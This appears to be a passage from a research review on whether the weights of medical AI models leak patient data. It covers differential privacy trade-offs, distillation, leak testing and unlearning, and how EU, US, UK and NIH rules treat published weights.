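Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, trained models at several privacy levels on three datasets. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for the two classification tasks and the Dice score for outlining organs and tumours on CT. Guessing gives a Matthews coefficient of 0, and a perfect result scores 1 on either measure.

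| Task and dataset size | No privacy | ε of a billion or more | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying scans (1.3 million images) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Classifying skin lesions (10,000 images) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Outlining the liver (131 scans) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Outlining liver tumours (same scans) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Strong privacy protection lowered the score by about a tenth for a model trained on over a million images, but it made the tumour model, trained on 131 scans, useless. Models for small hospitals and rare diseases, which have less data, therefore lose the most performance.

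The column for enormous values of ε is the most contentious. At that level the mathematical limit is meaningless, but training still adds a little noise. When Ziller and colleagues tried to reconstruct the training images, they recovered all of them from models trained without noise and none from models trained with this small amount. Since the noise barely reduced accuracy, they conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

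Ziller and colleagues' argument is reasonable for reconstruction, but it applies less to a published classifier. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), the attacker could tamper with the model during training, as a dishonest partner in a project between hospitals might. The 100% recovery rate therefore doesn't apply to someone who only downloads the finished weights. The demonstrated risk from medical classifiers is membership inference, and such a large ε guarantees no protection against it. Ziller and colleagues consider that risk minor because the attacker must already have the record, but they overlook cases where being in the data reveals a diagnosis.

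A good starting model considerably reduces the performance lost to privacy protection. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compares five sets of starting weights for classifiers of five chest X-ray labels, trained on five datasets with 591,884 images in total. The table shows the average AUROC over the five datasets.

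| Starting weights | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Trained on labelled everyday photographs | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled web images | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Trained on MIMIC X-rays | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Trained on MIMIC X-rays with differential privacy | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Starting from MIMIC weights reduced the accuracy lost to strict privacy from 18 points to 5. With those weights, loosening ε from 1 to 9 recovered only about one of the five points, so a developer would give up a lot of protection to gain little accuracy. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern. AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 at ε = 1 with weights from photographs, and from 0.90 to 0.84 at ε = 0.7 with weights from MIMIC.

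Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation, which keeps the starting weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Training fewer weights adds less noise in total. On the two datasets they tested, this cut the remaining loss from 3.8 to 1.8 points and from 5.5 to 2.5 points.

The MIMIC weights came from a model already trained to recognise the same five labels, an advantage that other projects may lack. A hospital building a classifier for a different condition would probably lose more performance. The privacy guarantee covers only the X-rays used in the private training, so it doesn't protect the MIMIC patients. Protecting them as well, with ε = 7.93 for the MIMIC training, lowered performance by about another 5 points. The guarantee applies to each X-ray rather than each patient, and patients in one of the datasets had an average of 3.6 X-rays each.

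Accuracy was usually lowest for patients aged 70 or over. With the MIMIC weights, strict privacy widened the gap between the best and worst age groups only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.4 points. The team couldn't compare racial groups because the data didn't record race. Mohammadi and colleagues report that few medical studies look at subgroups, and that privacy often harms some groups more than others.

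Results for other kinds of data vary widely. In studies that Mohammadi and colleagues review, the AUROC of a classifier of abdominal CT scans fell only from 0.997 to 0.993 at ε = 8, while accuracy on skin images fell from 69% to 43% at ε = 3. For a generator of artificial health records, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.66 at ε = 1 and was still only 0.68 at ε = 10.

*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (2024) describes the choice of ε as a matter of policy. Researchers can calculate the risk and accuracy at each level, but not how much accuracy is worth giving up to reduce the risk. Anyone judging a release needs to know ε, δ, whether the guarantee covers records or patients, and which stages of training it covers. Mohammadi and colleagues found that many papers omit some of these details. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a software vendor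 might promise that re-identification will be impossible. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations assess such claims.

### Distillation

Distillation avoids training the published model directly on private records. A hospital trains a "teacher" model on its own records and uses it to label text from elsewhere. It then trains a new "student" model on the labeled text and publishes only the student.

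Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024), in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, tried this at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. They had about 37,000 imaging reports and 39,000 oncologists' notes, and trained teacher models on the documents from 80% of the patients. These models learned to recognise, for example, whether a cancer had grown or spread to the brain. They then labelled imaging reports and discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, and the student models learned to predict those labels.

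The students lost very little accuracy. Their AUROCs were above 0.90 for every outcome, both at Dana-Farber and at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The private records were also useful for making the labels. Students did worse when the labels came from Llama 3, a general language model with 70 billion weights, which the team had label a sample of the MIMIC text instead. One did no better than chance at telling whether an oncologist's note described any cancer.

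The evidence on privacy is much weaker. To test for leakage, the team deliberately overfitted a teacher to 100 notes and tried to tell those notes from 100 others. The attack's AUROC was 0.71 on this teacher and 0.55 on its student. But the student had failed to learn and gave nearly the same output for every note, so the attack would have failed on it regardless of any privacy protection. The test also used only 80 notes, and the margins of error overlap (0.59 to 0.82 for the teacher and 0.43 to 0.66 for the student). The team didn't report an attack on the accurate students it proposes to share.

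It is still plausible that those students leak less about Dana-Farber's patients than the teachers do, because they never processed the patients' notes and a few probabilities per document can't carry much text. But there is no guaranteed limit on what the labels might reveal, and Kehl and colleagues warn that the risk could be greater for models that generate text. The students were also trained on MIMIC notes, so they may leak those instead. Under the MIMIC team's guideline, only approved users could download the students.

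A method called PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), which Kehl and colleagues suggest as an extension, adds a guarantee. The developer divides the patients among many teachers and lets them vote on each label. If $v_c$ teachers choose label $c$, the student receives

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \left(v_c + \text{Lap}(1/\lambda)\right),$$

where Lap is random noise, and a smaller λ means more of it. Suppose 90 of 100 teachers say that a report describes cancer and 10 say it doesn't. Removing one patient can change only one teacher's vote, and a few votes' worth of noise hides that without changing the result. If all of a patient's records go to the same teacher, the guarantee covers the whole patient. The drawbacks are that each teacher learns from only a hundredth of the patients and that every label uses up some of the privacy budget.

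### Testing for leaks before release

A developer can test a model for leaks more thoroughly than most attackers can, because the developer knows which records were in the training data. *De-identification is not enough* reports a test of this kind. The developer sets aside some patients from the same hospital before training, then checks whether an attack can distinguish them from the training patients. If the weights will be public, the attack should also use them. Models that generate text or images also need extraction tests, with prompts based on what an outsider might know.

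Such tests can also catch mistakes in differential privacy. If δ is negligible, an attack's detection rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate multiplied by $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attack that detects 10% of training records and wrongly flags 1% of others therefore implies that

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.10}{0.01} \approx 2.3.$$

If the developer claimed ε = 1 and the test was large enough to rule out chance, the software or the calculation must contain an error.

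Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because passing shows only that the attacks the developer tried didn't work, and someone may invent a better one after the weights are public. An average result can also hide a few exposed patients. If the test finds some, removing their records and retraining the model may not solve the problem. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) describes experiments on image classifiers in which removing the most exposed records made others vulnerable that had seemed safe.

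### Protections that end with the download

The operator of a hosted model can block replies that match a training note, or return a diagnosis without its probability. These measures make attacks harder, but a filter for matching text misses paraphrases and can itself leak information. Dwork and Roth point out that refusing to answer a question may reveal something. If a model refuses to continue a passage because it matches a training note, the refusal confirms that the note was in the training data.

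Output filters, hidden probabilities and refusal training don't protect downloadable weights. A filter is a separate program that runs after the model, so users can leave it out. They can also read the model's exact output probabilities. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for patient information, but users can retrain it to comply.

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model by exchanging weight updates while their records stay on site, and encryption can hide the records during training. With either method, the finished weights still depend on the records and can leak them unless the developer adds a protection such as differential privacy.

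### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing a record's influence from a model after training, for instance because a patient has withdrawn consent. The only sure way is to retrain from scratch without that patient's records, which for a large model may cost as much as the original training. A developer who has trained separate models on separate groups of patients, as in PATE, needs to retrain only the model that used those records and any student model trained from it.

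Methods that need less computing power adjust the existing weights until the model does badly on the record in question. The model may stop reproducing a note but still retain traces of it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested this on general language models by rounding their weights to four bits, a common way to fit a model on a smaller computer. Methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness left, on average, 21% of the material they were meant to remove before rounding and 83% after. People who download a medical model may round its weights to fit their own computers and unintentionally bring back what the developer tried to remove.

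Even perfect retraining removes only what the model learned from the deleted records. If a mother's notes describe her child's illness, deleting the child's records leaves that description in the training data. The retrained model also learns general patterns from the remaining records, so it may still predict the patient's condition from symptoms.

Unlearning also doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded or other models built from them. Publishing a corrected version may help an attacker, who can compare it with the old one to see which records the developer removed.

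## Are model weights personal health data in law?

Privacy law protects information about identifiable people. If a weights file counts as this kind of information, publishing it discloses patient data to everyone who downloads it. The developer then needs a legal ground for the disclosure, and in Europe patients can ask what data the file holds about them and sometimes demand that the data be deleted. If the weights are anonymous, European data protection law doesn't restrict their publication or give patients any rights over them.

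The answer also matters to a hospital that uses someone else's model. In the EU, if the weights contain personal data, the hospital should check that the developer trained the model lawfully. If the weights are anonymous, a developer's unlawful training doesn't make the hospital's use unlawful. Either way, the developer needed a legal basis to train on identifiable records.

### The European test

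The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, whether this definition covers models trained on personal data. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that only some of these models are anonymous, so regulators must judge each one.

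A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data from its outputs, deliberately or by accident. Regulators consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time, the available technology and any other information that would help.

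Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, so a hospital can't rely on an average score, which may hide a few highly exposed patients. The EDPB also mentions that a model may allow membership inference, so a classifier could fail the test without reproducing a record.

A regulator may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a hospital's employees can use, because nobody knows who will attack the public one or how. The EDPB also recognises that output filters may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model.

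### The evidence a developer needs

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with documents. The EDPB suggests that regulators look at how the developer chose and reduced the training data, what it did to prevent overfitting, and whether it used differential privacy. It also suggests that they look for the ratio of training data to weights, and for reports of who tested the model, when and how. The tests might cover membership inference, reproduction of training text and reconstruction of records.

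If the documents don't show that the protections work, the regulator can find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data. *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) also emphasises how much depends on who must prove that data is anonymous. A developer who has never tested a model for leaks is therefore in a weak position in Europe.

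The opinion expressly does not analyse the GDPR's stricter rules for special categories of data, which include health data. This omission matters only when a clinical model fails the anonymity test, which is the same for all models. The opinion explains when a developer can rely on its "legitimate interests" to process personal data, but for health data the developer also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or research that a law permits with safeguards. These exceptions can cover training inside a hospital, but it is hard to see how most of them could cover publishing patient data online.

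### Who has to be unable to identify the patient?

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse. It passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and Deloitte said it could not match the codes to people. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026), in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, write that the judgment was helpful but led to differing interpretations.

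Under the ruling, the SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty applied when the SRB collected the comments and could identify who wrote them. When a hospital tells patients who will receive their data, it may likewise have to include recipients that can't identify them.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comment until October, apply the ruling to several examples, including a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on what it could do with them. The same reasoning could help with a credentialed release of weights, because the developer knows who the recipients are and can assess what they are likely to have.

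Anyone could obtain openly released weights. The closest precedent in the draft is *OC v Commission*, a case about a press release. The Court considered whether the press release's likely readers could identify someone from it, and those readers included investigative journalists with better research skills than most people. Public weights should therefore have to withstand attacks by the most capable people reasonably likely to try. These might include a privacy researcher, a relative who knows when the patient saw a doctor, or a criminal with stolen hospital records.

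The developer also can't rely on its own inability to identify anyone. In *Scania*, a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court held that the numbers were indirectly personal data for the manufacturer that supplied them if the repairers who received them could link them to people. A hospital that deletes its training records before publishing a model could be in the same position. A test that depends on the recipient therefore gives little relief to anyone who publishes weights openly.

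Stalla-Bourdillon criticised the Court's earlier cases for considering the expected uses of data while neglecting attackers who were never meant to receive it. The draft guidelines partly address this. They assume that people will obey the law unless there is evidence otherwise, such as weak enforcement or similar past breaches. A contractual ban doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so the terms that users accept in a gated release add only limited support.

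The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people. This weakens Ghassemi's argument, at least as a legal defence, that someone with a patient's laboratory results has little reason to attack a model. The cost of an attack and the value of what an attacker could learn still matter.

Anonymous data can also become personal again if a new attack makes identification likely, and those who process it then become responsible for it. The EDPB recommends building in a safety margin and reassessing the risk from time to time. If the risk has grown, all the developer of an open model can do is stop distributing it.

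### Which inferences count?

The draft guidelines describe data as safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or draw certain inferences from it. Weights contain no separate records, so inference is usually the main concern. An inference counts if it is about an identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge.

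The last requirement resembles the comparison behind differential privacy. Let $D$ be the training data, $D'$ the same data without one patient's records, and $A$ the training procedure. Someone uses the finished model and other information $K$ to judge whether a fact $S$ is true of that patient. The inference relies on the patient's records if

$$\Pr[S \mid A(D), K] \neq \Pr[S \mid A(D'), K]$$

by a significant amount. If the two probabilities are about the same, the model has only learned something about patients in general.

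This is close to McSherry's view of studies like the warfarin one. In that study, only the 3 percentage points that came from participants' own data would count against the formula. By contrast, when Ronaghi and colleagues' model inferred HIV from appointment details, nearly all of its advantage over guessing came from the patients' own notes.

Differential privacy for each patient limits how much including one patient's data can change the probability of any training result, so it is probably the strongest evidence of anonymity a developer can offer. But the guarantee is weak when ε is large, and the EDPB doesn't set an acceptable value. A developer who reports only that it used differential privacy has therefore given very little evidence that the model is anonymous.

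An attack can succeed in law even if it works on only one person. But in one example from the EDPB's draft, someone infers salaries from a company's data, gets only one right with any confidence, and can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't count this as a successful identification. Relying on this example would be risky for a developer, because an attacker with good reference models can often tell which patients are highly exposed.

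### The Hamburg view

Hamburg's data protection authority took a much simpler position in a discussion paper in July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion. It argued that large language models store no personal data, so storing a model doesn't involve processing personal data. On this view, patients would have no right to see or delete anything in the weights, although they would keep their rights over what users type into a system and what it produces. Training on personal data would still have to be lawful, but unlawful training wouldn't make later use of the model unlawful.

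The authority reasoned that a language model breaks text into tokens and stores numerical relationships between them, and that a token, unlike an IP address or a vehicle number, doesn't refer to a particular person. It also doubted that attacks to extract training data were practical enough to count as means that people are reasonably likely to use.

*IAB Europe*, a 2024 case described by Stalla-Bourdillon, weakens the first argument. The case concerned strings of characters that recorded users' advertising preferences. Many users could have the same preferences, but the Court treated a string as personal data because an organisation could combine it with an IP address. Data can thus be personal even if it identifies nobody on its own. The comparison with model weights is imperfect, since each string came from one user and each weight reflects many patients.

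The second argument is plausible for a patient mentioned once in a general model's enormous training data, but not for Ronaghi and colleagues' model, which readily copied passages from patients' notes. The EDPB's case-by-case approach fits this evidence better, and national regulators must take the utmost account of that approach.

### A proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the changes to the GDPR were meant to make compliance easier while leaving its core intact. One would have changed the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify anyone, even if a later recipient could.

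That last part could have mattered a great deal for open weights, because a developer that could not identify patients from its model might have been able to treat the model as anonymous and publish it, even if someone who downloaded it could identify them.

The EU's data protection regulators, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the new definition in *Digital Omnibus* (2026). They argued that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the law's protection. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when data stops being personal after an organisation replaces the names with codes.

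Member state governments agreed with them on the definition. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition. It also adds wording on when a person is identifiable and some exemptions for scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

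The European Parliament discussed a first draft of its own changes in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), but had not settled its position by late October. Negotiations can't begin until it has, so the current definition still applies.

The package also includes a new exception for sensitive data in AI. The EDPB and EDPS describe it as covering "incidental and residual" processing, such as when health details turn up in text collected for another purpose. It probably would not cover a developer who deliberately trains a model on patient records.

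### The United States

HIPAA protects health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to do so. De-identified information is exempt, and Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that information can qualify as de-identified in two ways.

Under Safe Harbor, the more common method, an organisation removes the 18 listed kinds of identifier. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains, alone or with other information, to identify a patient. Under Expert Determination, the other method, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small. The law sets no numerical threshold for that risk. The expert considers who is likely to receive the information, and in an open release that could be anyone.

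These rules are designed for records, and a weights file has no field for a name or a date. Removing identifiers from the training data may not be enough to satisfy the rules, because the knowledge condition must also be met. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that evidence of a model reproducing patient information, or helping someone link records to people, could cast doubt on whether it is met. They also describe the law on this point as uncertain.

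Under 2012 guidance from the US health department, an organisation does not have actual knowledge that someone could identify patients in its own release merely because it knows of studies showing how to re-identify data. A hospital that has read Knolle and colleagues' paper could therefore probably still use Safe Harbor. It would be in a much weaker position if its own tests had shown its model producing details that identified a patient.

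This discourages hospitals from testing their models, because what they learn may prevent them from using Safe Harbor. In the EU, by contrast, failing to test counts against the developer. Expert Determination is the better choice for a model with a real risk of leakage, because the expert can take the test results into account.

HIPAA also doesn't apply to many of the people and organizations involved. It covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, firms that process claims, and contractors that handle patient data for any of these. It generally doesn't cover a technology company that trains a model on de-identified records, a model hub, or a person who downloads the weights. It wouldn't normally cover a newspaper or life insurer that extracted a diagnosis from the weights either.

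State law can fill some of these gaps. In 2024 California amended its consumer privacy law to clarify that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. That is closer to the European approach, but the California law exempts much of the patient information that HIPAA covers.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has not adopted the Hamburg view. In its December 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI, the ICO rejected the general claim that models don't store personal data. It warned that they may retain training data in a form that others can retrieve, with particular implications for openly available models. It said more research was needed on when this happens, so it gave developers no detailed test for weights.

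The ICO's older guidance on AI identifies some models that contain personal data by design. A support vector machine keeps some of its training examples to mark the boundary between categories, and a nearest-neighbour model compares each new patient with stored patient records. Both are common in medical research. Publishing such a model can disclose some patients' records even if no one attacks it.

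For other models, developers can use the ICO's 2025 guidance on anonymisation. It recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone and can use the internet, public documents and ordinary investigation. The intruder doesn't normally have specialist skills or commit crimes, although developers may need to imagine a more capable one for more valuable data. This test is easier to pass than one that includes cybercriminals, but a reasonably competent intruder is more dangerous than before if they can use a language model to link pieces of information.

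### Erasure and withdrawn consent

Under the GDPR, patients can demand erasure if an organisation has processed their data unlawfully, or if it relied on their consent and they withdraw it. There are exceptions, including for research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair.

Withdrawing consent does not make earlier training on a patient's data unlawful. If the weights are anonymous, the developer can keep using and sharing them. If they contain the patient's data, keeping or publishing them is further processing, so the developer must either have another legal ground or retrain the model without the patient's records.

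The EDPB says that when a model was trained unlawfully, regulators can impose measures including fines and deletion of some of the training data, the whole dataset or the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, and the regulator can consider whether retraining would be enough. Deleting a large model trained on thousands of hospitals' records over one patient's data would be hard to justify if retraining could fix the problem.

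Copies are harder to deal with. The GDPR normally requires an organisation that erases personal data to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The developer has a list of accounts to contact if the release was gated, but after an open release it may be able to do little more than post a notice. A hospital that has downloaded the weights for its own purposes may have to respond to patients itself.

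Some patients have no consent to withdraw because they never gave it. The ethics boards that approved MIMIC, for example, waived the consent requirement. Other patients did consent, but not necessarily to having their data used to train a model. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a scenario in which patients agree to clinical research and a developer later uses their data to train a general-purpose AI system without asking again. Removing names before training doesn't solve this problem if the records are still personal data.

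US patients have fewer rights. HIPAA gives them no general right to have their records deleted, and a patient who withdraws permission can't undo what an organisation has already done while relying on that permission. However, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has sometimes required companies to destroy models. In 2022 a settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent, along with any algorithms built from that data.

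### What can leave the European Health Data Space?

The European Health Data Space is an EU law that will give researchers and companies a common way to apply for health records across the member states, for permitted purposes that include training and testing AI systems. It came into force in March 2025, and Tonekaboni and colleagues note that it is still in a transition period. Most of the rules on research use apply from March 2029.

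Successful applicants will have to work inside a secure research environment. The national bodies that grant access will check what users want to download and allow only non-personal data to leave. Users will also have to publish their results within 18 months of finishing, and those results may contain only anonymous data.

The law has no separate test for model weights, so whether they can leave will probably depend on the GDPR's definition of anonymity. Users can export and publish anonymous weights, but a model whose weights aren't anonymous will have to stay inside, where others might be able to query or test it but not download it. The access bodies will therefore need either a way to check models for leaks or strict rules on how users train them. Nobody can tell whether a list of weights identifies a patient just by reading it, whereas someone can check a spreadsheet of averages by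 comparing it with the raw data.

Patients will be able to opt out of research use without giving a reason. This will keep their records out of later projects but won't affect projects that already have a permit. A company that already has a permit could therefore still train its model on the records of a patient who opts out later.

### Applying the tests to two models

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the weights of a chest X-ray classifier trained on 200,000 images, without names or dates, from all kinds of patients. Suppose also that a group of family practices wants to publish the weights of a note generator like Ronaghi and colleagues', trained on notes that still contain names and dates. The table gives the likely legal result for each, although a court or regulator could disagree.

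| Question | X-ray classifier | Note generator |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone extracted records from a similar model? | No | Yes, long passages of notes |
| What could an outsider learn? | Whether an X-ray they already have was in the training data | Sensitive diagnoses, from a name and appointment details |
| EU | Possibly anonymous, with good evidence | Personal data |
| US | Probably de-identified | Protected health information, if HIPAA covers the publisher |
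| UK | Possibly anonymous, with good evidence | Personal data |

The main doubt about the classifier is membership inference against a few highly exposed patients. A strict reading of the EDPB's opinion would make the model personal data, because the likelihood of learning something about those patients isn't insignificant. The draft guidelines may be more lenient, since they count an inference only if it could affect the patient's rights or interests. Learning that someone once had a chest X-ray at a large hospital will rarely affect either. The result would be different if the hospital had trained the classifier only on patients with HIV.

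To claim in the EU that the model is anonymous, the hospital would need to test each patient's exposure, including to attacks that use the weights. In the US, it would have a reasonable case under Safe Harbor that the model is de-identified. An attacker who starts with a named X-ray already knows whose it is, so the model doesn't identify the patient, although it may reveal something new about them.

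The note generator fails in all three places, because appointment details are easy to obtain. The practices couldn't use Safe Harbor because the training data was full of names, and no careful expert would call the risk very small after seeing the test results.

The law is least clear for a model that can reproduce de-identified notes from its training data, as Me-LLaMA can. The same weights could count as de-identified in the United States and as personal data in the European Union. Under HIPAA, a developer could argue that the training notes already met the Safe Harbor conditions and that the copied passages contain no names. Under the GDPR, notes without names can still be personal data if someone could recognise the patient from an unusual illness or accident, and the developer would have to show that this was very unlikely for every patient.

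## What do the holders of patient data allow?

Most developers of clinical models train them on records that another organisation controls. They get access by signing an agreement or by working inside that organisation's computer system. Either way, the organisation can forbid them from releasing a model's weights, even when privacy law would allow it.

### A precedent from genetics

Custodians faced a similar problem in 2008 with genetic studies. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had recently set up dbGaP, a database for studies that look for links between genetic variants and disease. As NIH (2013) explains, it has an open tier, where anyone can download data, and a controlled tier, where researchers have to apply for access. NIH kept individual genomes in the controlled tier but at first put summary statistics, such as how common each variant was among the patients, in the open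 tier.

Homer and colleagues (2008) showed that these statistics could reveal who had taken part. The attacker needs the person's own genetic data and a reference group of similar ancestry. For each variant $j$, the test calculates

$$D_j = |Y_j - P_j| - |Y_j - M_j|,$$

where $P_j$ is the variant's frequency in the reference group and $M_j$ its frequency in the study. $Y_j$ is the person's own frequency, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because everyone has two copies of most genes. If the person took part, their DNA pulled $M_j$ slightly towards $Y_j$, so $D_j$ tends to be positive.

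Suppose a study has 500 participants and a genetic variant's usual frequency is 0.4. A participant with the variant on both copies raises the study's frequency by (1 − 0.4)/500 = 0.0012. Chance differences between groups of this size are more than ten times as large, so one variant reveals almost nothing about whether the person took part. Over many variants, the chance differences tend to cancel out, but the participant's effect adds up. With $s$ independent variants and $N$ participants, the strength of the evidence that the person took part grows roughly with $\sqrt{s/N}$. Publishing 500,000 frequencies instead of 50 can therefore make that evidence up to 100 times as strong.

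NIH moved the statistics to the controlled tier but couldn't recall copies already downloaded. Braun and colleagues (2009) then found that the test produced far more false positives in practice than its inventors had believed, because its results depend heavily on how well the reference group matches. In 2018 NIH reopened the statistics from most studies but kept controls on those that the submitting institutions considered sensitive, for example because they involved a stigmatised condition or a small community. In a draft policy, NIH (2025) lists genomic summary results among the data that typically need no controls.

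The case shows that numbers averaged over many people can still reveal who they were, which is also true of weights. It also shows that a custodian can impose a strict rule in response to a new attack and relax it once researchers understand the risk better. But it is a weaker argument for relaxing rules on weights. A custodian can estimate the risk from a table of frequencies before publishing it, because each frequency depends on the participants in a simple, known way. There is no such formula for a neural network, so someone has to attack each model to estimate its risk. A model that generates text can also reproduce a patient's notes, which a table of frequencies can't. The precedent is therefore more relevant to a classifier, where the main risk is membership inference, than to a text-generating model.

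### NIH's pause on generative models

NIH's current rule on weights comes from its March 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. It covers generative models trained on controlled-tier genomic data and the accompanying health information. NIH classifies these models, including their weights, as "data derivatives", so the restrictions on the original data also apply to them.

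Approved users may still train such models if NIH has approved the project, but they can't publish them. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. The notice is not entirely consistent, because NIH also writes that merely training these models may risk disclosing data and "thus, violates" the agreement.

The underlying contract, the NIH Data Use Certification Agreement, gives access to the data for one year at a time. When a project closes, the team must destroy every copy of the data and every derivative. A lead researcher who moves to another university has to close the project and apply again from there. Under the 2025 notice, that means deleting any generative model and starting over. Teams can avoid deletion by renewing a project each year, and NIH suggests doing so until it issues further guidance.

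These rules make it hard to check published results. The agreement lets an institution keep an encrypted copy of the minimum data it needs to support its published findings, but nobody may use that copy for new research. NIH doesn't say whether a generative model could count as part of that data, and the 2025 notice forbids keeping one and mentions no exception. If the team has to delete the model, nobody can rerun it. An approved outsider could request the same data and train a new one, but that tests the method rather than the original model.

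Under the agreement, NIH can tell a team in writing to transfer its data derivatives to a controlled-access repository before closing the project. If NIH did this with models, other approved researchers could download them, much as they can download Clinical-T5 from PhysioNet.

NIH's concern is reasonable, since a generative model of genomes is designed to produce realistic ones. But some researchers see such models as a way to protect privacy. *Learning inherent genetic patterns and trait associations with deep generative models* describes models that produce artificial genotypes. Its models of Holstein cows were released on GitHub, and the paper presents them as a compact, privacy-preserving way to share genotypes. For the study's human data, which came from UK Biobank, the paper refers readers to UK Biobank's own application process.

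### Where this leaves classifiers

NIH names only generative models in the notice and doesn't define them. A model that writes text or produces artificial genomes clearly counts, but it's less clear whether a model like Bio_ClinicalBERT, which fills in missing words, does.

Classifiers are not clearly exempt either. The agreement defines a data derivative as data derived from controlled-access datasets. Its examples are imputed datasets (in which software has filled in missing variants) and single genetic variants, and NIH can designate others. A classifier's weights are derived from the data in the ordinary sense, so a strict reader could apply the same bans to them.

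On the other hand, NIH designated generative models explicitly, which suggests it didn't think the definition obviously covered models. It also strongly encourages users to publish their findings. A formula that predicts heart disease from 100 variants is a finding, and its 100 coefficients are its weights. If every set of weights were a data derivative, researchers would need written permission to print that formula in a paper. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies to a neural network with 10 million weights.

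NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (April 2026) revised the terms for developers who build tools for its data repositories. The new terms still ban sharing data derivatives without approval and require developers to destroy them when a project ends, but they don't mention AI models. A team with a large classifier should therefore ask NIH for written approval before publishing it, as the agreement allows.

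Whether a model is generative is also only a rough guide to risk. A nearest-neighbour classifier contains its training records, whereas a generator trained with strict differential privacy for each patient can reveal very little about any one patient.

### NIH's consultations and draft policy

In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published two months after the notice, NIH described its ban on sharing these models as a pause and said it intended to provide guidance on how researchers could keep and share them. It asked how likely the models were to leak data, which privacy technologies might help and what else could reduce the risk. The consultation closed on 16 July 2025. Three of the five studies NIH listed as examples were about language models, which may not memorise data in the same way as a model of genomes.

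NIH's draft Controlled-Access Data Policy of December 2025 doesn't mention AI models. It lists 11 types of data that NIH-funded researchers would have to protect through controlled access, including genomic data, personal health data and scans of the head. Researchers could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly consented and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a federal law or international agreement allowed it.

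This policy would cover far more than genomics, and it could affect weights indirectly. NIH's definition of personal health data includes information that reveals a person's past, present or future health. A model that reproduces passages from patients' notes might meet that definition. If so, a gated release on Hugging Face wouldn't be enough, because NIH doesn't count a repository as controlled-access if it only requires users to register. Someone has to check each applicant's identity and review the request before granting access.

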